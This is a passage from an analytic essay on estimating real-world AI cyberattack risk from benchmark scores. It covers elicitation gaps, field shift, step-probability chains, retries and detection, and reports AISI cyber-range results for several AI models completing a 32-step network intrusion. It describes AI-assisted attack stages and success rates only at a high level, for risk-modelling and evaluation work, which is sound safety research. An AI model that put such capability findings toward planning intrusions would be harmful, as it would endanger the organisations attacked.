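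Field records can also help researchers choose what to test. Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified seven common types of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the stages where AI could most reduce attackers' costs and built a benchmark of 50 challenges. Such records could also supply rough weights for the reweighting formula, which requires the frequency of each type of attack but not its success rate.

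### Giving t a distribution

The measured effects of AI defenders range from about zero to nearly 5, so a single value of t won't suit every target. For small companies with no security staff, a trapezoid centred on zero, like the one Zivich and colleagues used, seems reasonable because the test guarantees a way in, while real attackers have more time and can choose their victims. For well-defended companies, most of the probability might lie between 1 and 3. These ranges are judgements, and a panel of security specialists could improve on them.

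Using the average t for every target can give a very wrong answer. Suppose attackers succeed 67% of the time in the test, and t in the field is zero for half of the targets and 4.8 for the other half. Attackers would then succeed 34% of the time in the field, but applying the average t of 2.4 to every target would give only 15%.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, each run should therefore include targets with different values of t. The general effectiveness of defences, which the analyst is uncertain about, should vary only between runs, as with g.

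If analysts can't agree on a distribution for t, they can calculate how large t would have to be to change a decision. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a related approach that finds the range of possible results for a given limit on how much the study and the target population differ. Suppose a company would add safeguards if attackers could succeed more than 10% of the time in the field. With a test result of 52% and no elicitation gap, t would have to be at least 2.3 for the company to go without the safeguards. Specialists may find it easier to judge whether defences are that effective than to agree on a distribution.

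Any estimate of t applies to one version of a test at one time. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, an effect that attack-only tests leave out, so t could rise even if the test stays the same. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which should lower t. An analyst who kept the old value for the new ranges would be correcting for the absence of defenders that the test already includes.

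## From single steps to a whole attack

Most hacking tests cover one skill at a time, so even after correcting for the elicitation gap and the field shift, an analyst may know only the chance of completing a single step. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of completing them all:

p(whole attack) = p(step 1) × p(step 2 | step 1) × p(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The chance that a whole attack succeeds is found by multiplying together the chances that each step succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. This is exact even when the steps aren't independent. In a long attack, small changes in each step's chance of success greatly change the result. If each of 32 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the attack succeeds 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 90%, it succeeds 3% of the time.

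### Why average step rates give the wrong answer

Testing each step separately gives its average success rate over all targets, including those where attackers would have failed at an earlier step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each step succeeds 90% of the time at the half of companies with weak defenses and 10% of the time at the other half. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. But 59% of attacks on the weakly defended companies succeed and almost none on the others do, so the true rate is about 30%.

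The chain rule gives the right answer here if the analyst uses each step's success rate among attackers who completed the earlier steps. The first step succeeds 50% of the time, but nine in ten of the attackers who complete it are inside a weak company, so the second step succeeds 82% of the time. The third succeeds 89% of the time, and the last two about 90%. Separate tests don't capture this rise because each one uses the full mix of companies. An analyst who knows which companies are weak can instead multiply the step rates within each group and then average the results.

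Without that knowledge, average rates for the steps allow a wide range of success rates for the whole attack. If each of 32 steps succeeds in 98% of attempts, all 32 could succeed together in anywhere from 36% of attempts (if every failure falls in a different attempt) to 98% (if the failures all fall in the same attempts).

For SaferAI's cyber models, Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each step given only that the previous step had succeeded. They argue that this is equivalent to the full chain rule because the attack fails if any step fails. That is true if attackers can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. In the example, an expert who took the question literally, and imagined attackers who had completed the previous step but perhaps not the others, would give 82% for each of the last four steps. The product of all the steps' chances would be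 23% instead of 30%. Basing the estimates on the AI model's benchmark score accounts for steps made easier by the AI's skill, but not for those made easier by a careless victim.

### When later steps are harder than tests suggest

Lost context and accumulated mistakes cause error in the other direction, because they make a step harder in a whole attack than in a test of that step alone. In such a test, the AI model starts with a clean history and a working target, but thirty steps into an attack it may have lost a password it found earlier or crashed a server it now needs.

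Long runs make some loss of context likely. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the software replaced the older part of the history with a summary whenever the history exceeded 130,000 tokens, and a single run could use millions. They also cite studies in which longer runs made performance worse. On their medical benchmark, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

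Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each succeeds 98% of the time when tested separately. If the success rate in a real attack instead falls by 0.2 percentage points with each step, from 98% to 91.8%, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time rather than 52%. Step tests alone can't show whether this effect or the difference between weak and strong companies is larger.

### Retries, routes, partial success and detection

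Attackers can often retry a step, take another route, or profit from an unfinished attack, but they can also get caught. Each possibility has a simple formula, where p is the chance that one try succeeds.

| Possibility | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Up to r tries at a step | 1 − (1 − p)^r | Tries are independent and failures cost nothing |
| Two routes, both available | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Success on one route doesn't depend on success on the other |
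| Two routes, only one allowed | w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂, where w is the share who take route 1 | Attackers don't know which route will work on this target |
| Partial success | Sum over k of p(attack stops after step k) × damage at k | Damage depends only on how far the attack gets |
| Unlimited tries, with a chance d that a failed try ends the attack | p / (p + (1 − p) × d) | p and d stay the same, and only failures attract attention |

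Retries have the largest effect. An AI model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish a 32-step attack only 0.08% of the time. With three independent tries per step, it would finish 77% of the time. But suppose each step has a 10% chance of being impossible for the model, and the model otherwise succeeds 89% of the time on each try. The average is still 80%, but three tries per step now give only a 3% chance of finishing the attack.

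Real retries seem to fall between these cases. METR found that a model's attempts at a given task usually either all succeed or all fail, which suggests that the attempts are strongly dependent. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers up to 999 times, which raised success by 10 points on command-line tasks and 6 points on research mathematics. On the mathematics problems, 90% of the gain came within three submissions. Starting several separate attempts helped least on tasks where the environment keeps the model's changes, as a hacked network does.

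However, one attack on a network can make later ones easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that another model had already made in a target system, which saved time and money. If a company only partly repairs the damage from a failed attack, the next attacker may not have to start from the beginning.

SaferAI's risk models use three rules for combining techniques within a step. Under AND, the attacker needs every technique, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities. Under OR, any technique is enough and the attacker can try them all. Under CHOICE, any technique is enough but the attacker can try only one. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, the OR rule gives a 44% chance of success, and CHOICE gives 25% for an attacker who picks at random. The 44% is too high if the companies that resist phishing also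 keep their software up to date. At the extreme, if the flaw works only on companies that would also fall for phishing, having both options gives 30%.

Leaving out alternative routes makes an attack look harder than it is. Anterola and colleagues make this point about biological attacks, where attackers may have several ways to obtain or deliver an agent. If an analyst counts only one route for a stage like these, the estimate is a lower bound on the probability that attackers complete it.

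SaferAI treats every step as either a complete success or a failure and counts no damage from an unfinished attack. Suppose 30% of attacks finish and do $500,000 of damage each, and another 40% stop after stealing files worth $100,000. The all-or-nothing calculation gives $150,000 per attempt, but the true average is $190,000. Anterola and colleagues want future models to add up harm over all the ways an attack can end, which would include the damage from unfinished attacks.

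Detection limits the benefit of retries. An attacker with unlimited retries will eventually complete a step that succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the chance of completing the step is 97.6%, and the chance of completing 32 such steps is 45%. Analysts who count detection here should leave it out of the field shift to avoid counting it twice. Similarly, SaferAI sometimes omits the step of evading defences because the chances of the other steps already allow for it.

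### Finding the bottleneck

SaferAI identifies the steps where attackers most often fail with a measure called surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a step's conditional probability. The surprisals of the steps add up, so each step has a share of the total:

share of step i = log(p_i) / (log(p_1) + … + log(p_n))

For an attack whose three steps succeed 90%, 50% and 80% of the time, the shares are 10%, 68% and 22%. When criminals work without AI in SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies, gaining administrator rights is a bigger bottleneck than moving between machines. The order reverses when they use the AI of late 2025.

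A step can have a large share of the surprisal without being difficult in itself. In the example of weak and strong companies, all five steps are equally hard at any given company, but the first has 57% of the surprisal because it filters out most attacks on strong companies. It wouldn't make sense to spend 57% of the defence budget on that step.

AI may also help most with a step other than the biggest bottleneck. If AI raised the 80% step to 96% and left the others unchanged, all of the increase in the attack's chance of success would come from a step with only 22% of the surprisal. To measure AI's contribution, Murray, Quarks and colleagues divide each step's chance of success with AI by its chance without AI, then take the logarithm. Across their nine scenarios, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code, and causing the final damage.

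Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains in knowledge may barely raise the chance of a biological attack while physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. This is true in absolute terms. If planning succeeds 50% of the time and laboratory work 1% of the time, perfect planning raises the total chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. But that doubles expected harm, so the improvement matters even when another step is a severe bottleneck.

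### Measuring a whole attack on a cyber range

Evaluators can avoid multiplying the success rates of single steps by testing the whole attack at once. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to do this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI agent starts without credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials, and move through the network to a protected database.

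In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which succeeded in six of ten (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI, 2026).

| AI model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
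| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between the checkpoints could be due to chance. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three completions and 26% to 88% for six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the first had got stuck on it, which makes a real improvement more likely.

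AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the older ones generally got further with more tokens. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and write that performance showed no sign of levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they compared were still improving at the 100-million limit. The newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off at a high average, but still short of 32 steps, so more tokens alone might not prevent its remaining failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, but much earlier in the attack.

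In July 2026, AISI published results for two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At these prices, an attacker could afford many failed attempts, as long as they went undetected.

### Would step rates have predicted the results?

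The first Mythos checkpoint succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which test skills separately. If every step of the range had the same success rate, the model would complete all 32 about 0.004% of the time. It completed them all in 30% of its attempts. Many steps are presumably easier than the exercises, and the model can retry a step as long as it has tokens left. Multiplying the exercise rate would therefore have led an analyst to dismiss a capability the model already had.

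Average progress on the range gives a better prediction. Suppose every step has the same chance p, and an attempt ends at the first step the model can't complete. Then

expected steps completed = p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps, which implies a 97.6% chance of success at each step (p) and a completion rate of 46%. It completed three of its ten attempts, and a true rate of 46% would produce three or fewer completions about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a completion rate of 22%. It completed none of its ten attempts, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. The formula also overestimates the completion rate for GPT-5.5.

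The most likely reason is that a few steps are much harder than the rest. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether step 11 was too hard or the model had trouble sustaining a long attack. An average of 22 steps could mean that every attempt stopped at step 22 and none finished, or that 69% finished and the rest failed immediately. The first Mythos checkpoint's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps.

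The number of steps is a poor guide too. Cooling Tower has only seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but the newer Mythos checkpoint completed it half as often as The Last Ones, a 32-step range. If every step within a range were equally likely to succeed, these results would mean a success rate of 84% per step on Cooling Tower and 98.4% on The Last Ones.

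A fairer test of the chain rule would start an AI model afresh at each of the 32 steps, with everything it needs from the earlier ones, then multiply the step success rates and compare the product with the completion rate in full attempts. If the product were lower, that would suggest that attempts that succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next. If it were higher, that would suggest that the model loses context or accumulates mistakes during full attempts. The step rates would have to be very precise. If all steps are equally difficult, a completion rate of 30% requires a 96.3% success rate at each step, and a completion rate of 60% requires 98.4%. With 100 trials of each step, the standard error of each step's rate would be between one and two percentage points, about as large as that difference.

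### Using completions as a chance of attack success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al.) uses the completion rate directly as the chance that an attack succeeds for attackers at the level of a ransomware group, which is 20% with GPT-5.5 and 60% with Mythos Preview. It puts the chance below 5% for the models with no completions, but zero completions in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Opus 4.5 had the full 100 million tokens in only five of its 15 attempts, and zero out of five is compatible with a rate of up to 45%. The low average number of steps these models completed is better evidence that they were far from finishing.

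Anterola and colleagues also multiply step probabilities borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model, which gives a success rate of 8.4%. When they vary the chances of moving between machines and of extracting data, the rate is between 5% and 12%. Mythos Preview's result on the cyber range is seven times the 8.4% figure. Part of the gap arises because SaferAI's experts considered real companies, while the cyber range has no defenders and starts with the attacker already inside. The attacks also end differently, SaferAI's in ransomware and the cyber range's in control of the network. Anterola and colleagues regard the 8.4% as a placeholder and don't use it in their harm totals.

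Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected damage. About 73% of that comes from phishing and other common crime, which the range doesn't test. More capable attackers account for the remaining $18 billion or so. These totals depend on the researchers' assumptions about how AI changes the number and success of attacks, and on an estimate of global cybercrime damage, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The calculation leaves out any benefit AI gives defenders, ignores links between types of attack, and uses single values where a full model would use distributions. The researchers therefore place little weight on the exact figures, but are more confident that public access would add over $1 billion a year.

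The proposed threshold depends on how often a model completes the range, not on these totals. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once that rate was distinguishable from zero, with the token budget, software and number of attempts fixed in advance. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced extra safeguards for GPT-5.5 under its own cyber threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range more often than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no such threshold. The proposed threshold would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

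The rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't cross the threshold. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one completion. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because companies would find it harder to dispute than any particular percentage.

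## One complete update, worked with numbers

An analyst can combine the elicitation gap, the field shift and sampling error in one calculation. The example here covers a single attack step, such as gaining administrator rights on a company's network, and every number in it is invented. Let φ be the log-odds that attackers with the AI model complete the step in the field, given that they have completed the earlier ones. Let m be the log-odds of the success rate on test tasks that resemble the step. Then

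m = φ + t − g + e

The field shift t raises the test result, the elicitation gap g lowers it, and e is the sampling error.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| φ before the test | −2.197 ± 1 (a median success rate of 10%) |
| m | 0 (a success rate of 50% in the test) |
| e | 0 ± 0.4 (about 25 independent tasks) |
| g | 0.5 ± 0.5 |
| t | 2.0 ± 1.2 |

The number after each ± is a standard deviation. The calculation assumes that every unknown follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. These values of g and t would suit a carefully tested model and companies with reasonable defences.

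### The arithmetic

When the prior and the test error both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted average. Each source's weight is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a variance of 1, so its precision is also 1. An analyst who takes the score at face value sets t and g to zero.

| | Face value | Corrected | Corrected, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of t − g | 0 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
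| Field log-odds implied by the test | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Variance of that figure | 0.4² = 0.16 | 1.2² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 1.85 | 1.2² + 0.5² = 1.69 |
| Precision | 1/0.16 = 6.25 | 1/1.85 = 0.541 | 1/1.69 = 0.592 |
| Updated log-odds | (−2.197 + 6.25 × 0) / 7.25 = −0.303 | (−2.197 − 0.541 × 1.5) / 1.541 = −1.95 | (−2.197 − 0.592 × 1.5) / 1.592 = −1.94 |
| Updated median | 42% | 12% | 13% |
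| 95% interval | 26% to 60% | 2.8% to 41% | 3.0% to 41% |

With the corrections, the test raises the median estimate from 10% to about 12%, whereas taking the result at face value would more than quadruple the estimate. Testing on an unlimited number of tasks would add only 0.2 percentage points to the corrected median before rounding.

Expected harm depends on the average success rate rather than the median. The average is 13.4% before the test and 14.9% after the corrected update, so expected harm rises by about 11% if nothing else in the risk model changes. Taking the test score at face value would more than triple the estimate.

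### Why more tasks hardly matter

Before the test, the analyst expected an m of −2.197 + 1.5 = −0.697, a success rate of 33%. The actual result was 0.697 higher. The calculation divides this difference among the possible explanations in proportion to their variances, which are 1 for φ, 1.69 for t − g and 0.16 for sampling error. This assigns 35% of the difference to φ, 59% to t − g and 6% to sampling error. The analyst mostly concludes that the test was easier, relative to a real attack, than they had thought.

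A test with unlimited tasks would remove the 6%, but most of that would also go to t − g, and φ's share would rise only to 37%. If the analyst knew t and g exactly, even a test with three tasks would be roughly as informative as one with unlimited tasks is in this example.

### What the test can't separate

A model is non-identifiable if different values of its unknowns predict exactly the same data. Even a test with unlimited tasks would determine only the sum φ + t − g, which is zero in this example. A field success rate of 10% with t − g = 2.2 fits that result perfectly, and so does a field success rate of 50% with t − g = 0, so any preference between them comes from the priors.

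The same problem is common in epidemiology. Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, considers a survey that asks people whether they were exposed to something harmful. The true share equals the reported share minus a bias. Interviewing more people makes the reported share more precise but gives no information about the bias. Greenland argues that assuming no bias is itself a prior that puts all of its probability on zero, which is usually implausible. Taking a test score at face value likewise puts all of the probability on single, usually implausible values of t and g.

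An analyst with a reliable record of real attacks could find φ and calculate t − g, but could not determine t and g separately. If t − g is 1.5, then t could be 2.0 and g 0.5, or t could be 3.0 and g 1.5. Either pair would work for interpreting more results from the same test. But if the testers improve their methods and close the elicitation gap, the correction becomes t alone. A score of 50% on the improved test would then imply a field rate of 12% if t is 2.0, but only 5% if t is 3.0.

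Evidence on t and g must therefore come from experiments that change one and hold the other fixed. Testers can run the same AI agent on a network with and without defenders, which measures part of t. They can also repeat the same tasks with better tools and a larger budget, which gives a lower bound on g.

The two conditions need to differ clearly. *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) examines this for Hui and Walter's method, which needs two populations with different disease rates. With 2,000 people in total and rates only 10 percentage points apart, the estimated overall rate had a typical error of about 12 points. The data identified every unknown in principle, but the estimate was of little practical use. A cyber range with one weak defender could be similarly uninformative about t.

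### Different values of g and t

The prior and the test result are the same in every row of this table.

| Situation | t | g | Updated median | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 ± 1.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 12% | 13% |
| Strong defences | 3.5 ± 1.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| Well-measured defences | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 15% | 16% |
| Weak elicitation | 2.0 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 17% | 17% |
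| Undefended targets | 0 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 36% | 40% |
| Undefended targets and weak elicitation | 0 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 51% | 57% |

In the last row, the estimate rises fivefold, to above the face-value figure of 42%. Taking a score at face value is therefore not always the cautious choice. An analyst would probably also start with a higher prior for undefended targets, which would raise the estimate further.

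With strong defences, the same score lowers the estimate, because the analyst expected the model to complete 69% of such easy tasks and it completed only 50%. Adding tasks reduces uncertainty more in the last two rows, because sampling error is a larger part of the total when t and g are better known.

### Bias adjustment in medicine

Medical researchers often have to combine studies that differ in quality and relevance. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes internal from external bias. Internal bias distorts what a study set out to measure, while external bias arises because the study set out to answer a different question from the one of interest. Researchers identify the internal biases by comparing each study with an ideal version that has no internal bias, and the external biases by comparing that ideal version with the question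 of interest.

The ideal version of an AI test would use the same tasks but draw out every capability that attackers could. g is the difference between the real test and this ideal, and t is the difference between the ideal and a real attack. Writing down the ideal version settles in advance whether a difference counts toward g or t, which isn't always obvious. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a token limit can threaten either internal or external validity, depending on what the benchmark claims to measure.

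For each bias, assessors give a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues treat this range as the average plus or minus one standard deviation. A range of 0.8 to 3.2 would produce the t in the example. A security specialist who gave that range would think that a step with a 50% success rate in an ideal test would probably succeed between 4% and 31% of the time in the field.

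Turner and colleagues applied the method to eight studies of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to prevent an immune reaction that could harm a later baby. The adjustment almost tripled the variance of the combined estimate, but the evidence that the injection works remained strong. The largest study lost the most precision. Correcting only for biases that don't depend on how well the injection works nearly doubled its standard error, about the same effect as cutting its number of cases to a quarter. A large sample gives little protection against bias here, just as extra tasks add little in the AI example.

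In the medical work, Turner and colleagues suggest judging external bias without knowledge of the results. Security specialists could similarly estimate t before they learn the score, so that a worrying result doesn't lead them to call the test unrealistic. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* had one group of assessors with quantitative training judge internal bias and another group with knowledge of the subject judge external bias. An evaluator could ask machine learning engineers about g and security specialists about t.

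Some researchers use a simpler discount. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that weights randomised trials at 1, studies based on patient registries at 0.5, and case series at 0.2. Weights like these are easy to apply, but they don't correct an error whose direction the analyst already knows.

### Discrepancy terms in computer simulation

Scientists who fit a computer simulation to real measurements can add a discrepancy term for the difference between the simulation and reality. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives an example of leaving it out, in which a machine would convert effort into work at a rate of 0.65 if there were no friction. An analyst who ignores friction estimates this rate as 0.562 ± 0.029 from 11 observations and 0.571 ± 0.012 from 91. With unlimited observations, the estimate settles at 0.565. More data make the analyst more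 confident in a wrong answer, and the same would happen to someone who kept adding tasks to a test without allowing for the difference between the test and the real world.

With a vague discrepancy term, the estimate is less confident but still misses the true value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true value only when they used realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. For the machine, O'Hagan suggests assuming that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort increases. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can keep influencing the estimate however much data researchers collect.

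This work adds a reason to build knowledge of real defences into the distribution for t, instead of specifying only an average and a standard deviation. O'Hagan also warns that predictions outside the range of the data require even better knowledge of the discrepancy. An estimate of t from today's AI models might fail for much stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger models can get past defences that stop current ones.

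### Power priors

Researchers who want to reuse an old trial can raise its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 counts every old observation fully, a power of 0 discards them all, and a power of 0.1 makes ten old observations count as one new one. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best power for predicting new data. If N old observations are worth E new ones, then

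1/E = 1/N + 2D/k

Here k is the number of unknown parameters, and D measures how much the old and new data differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If D is above zero, E cannot exceed k/(2D), however large the old trial was.

Suppose the success rate is 50% in the test and 18% in the field, so t − g is 1.5. Then k is 1 and D is about 0.26. The 25 test tasks provide about as much evidence as 1.8 real attacks, and unlimited tasks would provide about as much as 1.9. These figures are rough because the general formula assumes larger samples, but they show the same ceiling as the main example.

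A power prior gives the test less weight but doesn't correct its bias. In the example, the best power of 0.07 would give an updated median of 18%, compared with 12% when the analyst also corrects for the test being too easy. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) notes that the ordinary version assumes the old and new data measure the same outcome and doesn't account for differences in scale. Completing a test task and completing a step in a real attack are different outcomes, so the analyst still needs t.

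Researchers can also estimate the power from the data, but this tends to be too cautious. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that the usual method never gives the old data full weight, even when they agree with the new data. An unreleased AI model has no field data to compare with the test, so the analyst has to choose the power by judgement.

### How a correction differs from ignoring the test

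Ignoring a test is equivalent to having unlimited uncertainty about t − g, or using a power of zero. In the original example, the corrected estimate of 12% is close to the 10% that an analyst would keep by ignoring the test, but other scores would have moved it further. With the same error, a test success rate of 5% would have lowered the estimate to about 5%, and a rate of 90% would have raised it to about 23%.

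Greenland warns that when the data can't identify the biases, an updated estimate isn't guaranteed to be better than the prior. If the true field rate is 10%, taking the score of 50% at face value moves the estimate from the correct 10% to 42%. A correction that uses a confident but wrong distribution for t could cause a similar error.

For this test, an evaluator with money for one more study should spend it on the field shift, t. After the corrected update, the standard deviation of φ is 0.81. Halving the uncertainty about t would reduce it to 0.66, while halving the uncertainty about g would reduce it only to 0.79, and running four times as many tasks would be expected to reduce it only to 0.80.

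### What to publish with a score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks developers to describe how they elicited a model's abilities, how uncertain the scores are, and what evidence would disprove their conclusions. Its checklist doesn't ask for numerical ranges for g or t, which others need to use a score in a risk model. Without these ranges, modellers tend to treat the score as exact. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assigns a 100% probability to one task being the hardest the AI can solve and 0% to every other task. A published range would let SaferAI's researchers spread that probability over several tasks.

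Human trials are too slow to repeat for every new AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using past trials to train a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This could narrow the estimate of t with fewer trials, although the predictions would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

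Some details of a test could help attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Evaluators could publish everything else in the following list.

| What to publish | Study that would narrow the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The attack step, the type of attacker and target, and the earlier steps that the attacker has completed | An analysis of real attacks that counts how common each combination is |
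| The result of every task and run, and the rule for scoring cheating, so that others can calculate e | Repeated runs, plus a separate set of comparable tasks |
| The model version, safeguards, tools and token budget, with success rates at several budgets and a range for g for each type of attacker | A re-test by an independent team with more computing, better tools and permission to retrain the model |
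| The assumed chance that the test misses a capability completely | The same test on models with planted skills |
| Every known difference between the test and a real attack, with a range for t that specialists chose before seeing the score | The same attack with and without defenders, and trials on isolated copies of real systems |
| Whether g and t are the same for weak and strong models, and whether several attack steps share the same errors | Tests of several models that change only the elicitation or only the defences |
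| The prior, and what the people who supplied it already knew about the model | A survey of forecasters before the test |
| A prediction that could prove the estimate wrong | An uplift trial whose organisers record the prediction in advance |
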